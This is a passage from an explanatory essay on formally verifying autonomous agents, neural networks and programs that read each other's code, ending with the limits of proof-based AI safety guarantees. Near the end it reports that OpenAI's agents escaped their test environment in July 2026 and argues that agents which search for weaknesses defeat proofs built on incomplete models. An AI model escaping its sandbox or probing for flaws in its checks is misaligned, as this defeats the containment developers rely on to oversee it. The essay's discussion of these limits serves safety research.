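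In one case study, they wrote a decision-making agent for an unmanned aircraft and translated three rules from British air regulations into logic. AJPF verified that the following always hold:

- If the agent believes that an object is approaching head-on, it believes that the aircraft's direction is to the right.
- If the agent believes that it is changing heading near an aerodrome, and does not believe that anyone has told it otherwise, it does not believe that its direction is to the right.
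- If the agent believes that it is taxiing, it believes that it has clearance to taxi.

The agent got its information from a simulated sensor unit, navigation manager and air traffic controller. The proof therefore does not show that a real sensor would detect an approaching aircraft, or that the aircraft would turn on the agent's command. The proof also covers only a very small part of the regulations.

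Fisher and colleagues note that verification can reveal inconsistencies between the rules. For example, the first two formulas conflict if the agent believes that it is turning near an aerodrome, that it has no other instructions, and that something is approaching head-on. Both formulas can hold only if the agent never has all these beliefs at once.

A failed proof can also reveal a problem. When Fisher and colleagues tried to prove that a satellite would always eventually return to its path, they found that a badly timed request to change position could leave the satellite trying to move to two places at once.

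People on the ground care whether the aircraft crashes, and a proof that the agent never intends a crash can't rule one out, because the agent's beliefs may be wrong. Fisher and colleagues accept that somebody must separately establish how accurate those beliefs are. But knowing what the agent will do given its beliefs already helps an observer predict it. If a Gwendolen program had a gap between belief and action like the one Okcu and colleagues found in language-model agents, AJPF could find it before anyone ran the program.

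*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) explains that the underlying framework works for many languages of this type, as long as they have an interpreter written in Java. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), which also uses Gwendolen and AJPF as its example, points out that AJPF checks the code the agent will actually run in advance, so the check does not slow the agent down. It also suggests translating the verified properties into natural language, so that people without training in logic can judge whether these match what they wanted.

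### Neural networks

Fisher and colleagues left agents that learn for future work. A neural network has no list of beliefs and plans to check. It consists of connected units, and the most common kind, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 if it is not:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

To verify a network, one usually tries to prove that its outputs stay within a certain range for every input in some other range. Suppose a tiny network receives the robot's charge x, as a fraction of a full battery, and sends the motor the signal

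y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x).

The engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. Since x is between 0 and 1, each unit outputs at most 0.5, so y is at most 1. This estimate is too loose because the two units are never positive together. The engineer can improve it by splitting the range of x at 0.5. In the lower half, the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most 0.5. In the upper half, it is the other way round. So y never exceeds 0.5, which proves the property.

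Most leading verifiers combine estimates and splitting in this way. In the worst case, each unit doubles the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have 2^300 cases, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Good estimates let a verifier skip most of them.

*Reluplex* (Katz, 2017) verified networks for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. They have about 13,000 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and were ten times as large as any networks verified before. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 13 tools attempted up to 3,618 problems about networks with between 100 and 138 million parameters. Somebody proposed problems about each of these networks, but the tools did not necessarily solve them all.

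Many of the problems involve checking whether an image classifier gives the same answer for every picture that differs only slightly from a given one. A proof covers only those pictures, not every picture the classifier might receive.

These tools' proofs can also be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, but the organisers generally don't know the correct answers in advance. They can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. They treat an answer that a property holds as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

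The networks in language-model agents are much larger. The biggest Qwen3 model that Hägele and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, over 200 times as many as the largest network in the competition. Defining what to prove is also harder. An engineer can specify an acceptable range for a steering angle, but nobody has a formula for all texts that reveal a company's secrets. The judge that Melo and colleagues proposed has the same problem.

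### How hard verification is

Finding an input that makes a network violate a property is in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Katz also showed that it is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem in NP. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that this holds even for simple properties of networks with one layer. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) extends the hardness result to networks that use only ReLUs and fills a gap in an earlier proof.

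The reason is that small networks can represent logic puzzles. In the problem called 3-SAT, one has a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c" and must determine whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies them all. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, represents each clause with four ReLUs. For the clause "a or b or c", with 1 for true and 0 for false, they compute

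(2/3) × [ReLU(a − 1/2) + ReLU(b − 1/2) + ReLU(c − 1/2)] − ReLU((a + b + c)/3 − 1/3).

If k of the three variables are true and k is at least 1, the first part equals k/3 and the second (k − 1)/3, so the result is 1/3. If none is true, the result is 0. A clause with "not c" uses 1 − c in place of c. The network adds the results for all m clauses, so its output is m/3 if the variables satisfy every clause and lower otherwise. Soltanalian proves that inputs between 0 and 1 never give a higher output than the same inputs rounded to 0 or 1. A verifier that can determine whether the output ever reaches m/3 can therefore solve 3-SAT.

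Soltanalian shows that such networks remain hard to verify even after a little random noise is added to every weight, so the difficulty does not depend only on how precisely the weights are arranged. If a verifier were always correct, and its average running time on the noisy networks were polynomial whatever the original network was, then randomised programs could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which most computer scientists doubt. This is still a worst-case result and does not show that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

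NP-completeness alone does not establish how long verification takes. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions, and its output is a linear function within each region, so one simple method of verification is to check the regions one by one. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units can have about 79 million regions if it has 5 inputs, and about 19 trillion if it has 10. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proved that no method can be much faster in general than checking every region if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed this hypothesis in 1999. It says that for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in a time proportional to 2^(εn).

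It is false. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, explain that algorithms published by OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 solve 3-SAT in time

2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. Ignoring constant factors, it is about 0.66n when n is 2^100 and 0.13n when n is 2^10,000. Brunner and colleagues suggest relying instead on an older, weaker hypothesis from 1990, equivalent to the claim that no algorithm reduces the exponent to a smaller power of n, such as n^0.99. They show that many lower bounds still hold under this hypothesis, with only slightly smaller exponents.

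The refutation removes one reason to expect that verifying networks must take exponential time, but it does not make verification practical. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) improved the analysis of that algorithm but still estimated that its proven running time beats the best older methods only for formulas with more than about 2^8,600,000,000 variables. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* notes that the result does not settle whether P equals NP, because the new algorithm is faster than exponential but not polynomial. If P and NP differ, no method can verify every ReLU network in polynomial time. The refutation also does not affect the hardness results from Froese and colleagues that rest on other assumptions.

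### Programs that read each other

Programs can also verify each other. Suppose two programs play one round of the earlier cooperation game, which game theorists call the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting means refusing to cooperate. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5.

Tennenholtz changed the game by letting each program read the other's source code before choosing. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes the solution: both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. Each player then gets 3. A player who submits any other program gets at most 1, because the opponent's program defects, so neither player can gain by switching. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

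This cooperation is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code makes the other copy defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the code does. The copies could not fix this by simulating each other, because neither simulation would end.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs instead. The paper's program, FairBot, uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, to search for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

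If two FairBots play each other, it seems equally consistent for both to cooperate or for both to defect. A theorem that Martin Löb proved in the 1950s shows that they cooperate. Let □P mean that the axioms can prove P. Löb's theorem states that

if the axioms prove □P → P, then they prove P.

The statement □P → P means that if P has a proof, then P is true. According to the theorem, the axioms can prove this statement only if they can also prove P.

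The proof uses a sentence Q that refers to itself and is equivalent to □Q → P, or "if this sentence has a proof, then P". If Q had a proof, the axioms would prove both □Q and □Q → P, and therefore P. The axioms can formalize this reasoning, so they prove □Q → □P. Together with the assumption that □P → P, this gives □Q → P, which is equivalent to Q. So the axioms prove Q, and therefore □Q. From □Q and □Q → P, they prove P.

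Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The first program cooperates if it can prove B, so □B → A. Similarly, □A → B.
2. So if both statements have proofs, both are true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" also provides a proof of each part: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Combining these gives □(A and B) → (A and B).
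5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "A and B".

Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it searches for, and both cooperate. The same argument cannot prove mutual defection, because FairBot searches only for a proof of cooperation and defects if it finds none.

A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs, but Barasz and colleagues note that the result still holds if each FairBot checks all proofs up to a large enough length. The two programs need not be copies and can even be in different programming languages. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives the same result and treats two FairBots as a program equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by switching programs. A player who switched to a program that does not provably cooperate with FairBot would face defection and get at most 1.

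FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against a program that always cooperates. For the second proof, it needs an extra axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. This is because FairBot defects against a program that always defects when there is no proof that the program will cooperate, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove that no such proof exists without assuming its own consistency.

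Two FairBots predict each other correctly before either has moved, which Foster and Young's players could not learn to do from each other's moves. The FairBots have each other's source code, and neither benefits from being unpredictable. FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, unlike a contrarian, which makes any forecast it receives false. This method works only if each program shows the other the code it really runs and that code is simple enough to prove things about. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that such programs are often very inefficient.

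### Proofs about the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes similar guarantees for advanced AI. Developers would need a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee could be quantitative, such as a probability of less than one in a million that a certain harm occurs. Developers would have to show that systems above some level of risk or capability are safe. The limits on general methods would not rule out this approach, because developers could decline to run any system for which they had no proof.

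Such a proof guarantees how the agent will behave only if the model's assumptions are true. The proof that the delivery robot never runs flat assumes that no trip uses more than 2 units of charge. If a broken lift forces the robot to take a long ramp that uses 4 units, a robot that sets out at level 4 will run flat, even though every step of the proof is correct.

One reply is to make the model more cautious. If the engineer assumes that a trip can use anything from 1 to 3 units, model checking shows that the robot can now reach level 1 but still never reaches 0. The engineer can also measure how much charge trips use and estimate how often a trip uses more than 3 units. If at most one trip in 10,000 does, the chance of this happening at least once in 1,000 trips is at most 10%. The engineer still has to test the robot to estimate that rate, but only for how much charge it uses, not for how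 it behaves with every sequence of parcels.

These replies are less convincing for a capable agent that looks for ways around its restrictions. Before OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026, someone could have correctly proved that they couldn't escape, using a model of that environment that left out the unknown security flaws. A robot encounters a broken lift by chance, but an agent that searches for weaknesses is especially likely to find the situations that a model leaves out.

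Defenders of the approach can answer that a test environment is software, so engineers can model its code much more precisely than they can model people or the weather. But the model may still not match what the computer does. Ladner and colleagues explain that many network verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers, so in borderline cases whether a network violates a property can depend on the software version.

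AI is making proofs and verifiers much easier to produce. Enter.co reports that OpenAI's model found its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October and checked it the next day with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The tool that came second in the 2026 verification competition took two months to write with Anthropic's Claude Code. People still have to decide what to assume about the world and which outcomes to rule out, and checking a proof cannot show whether they decided correctly.
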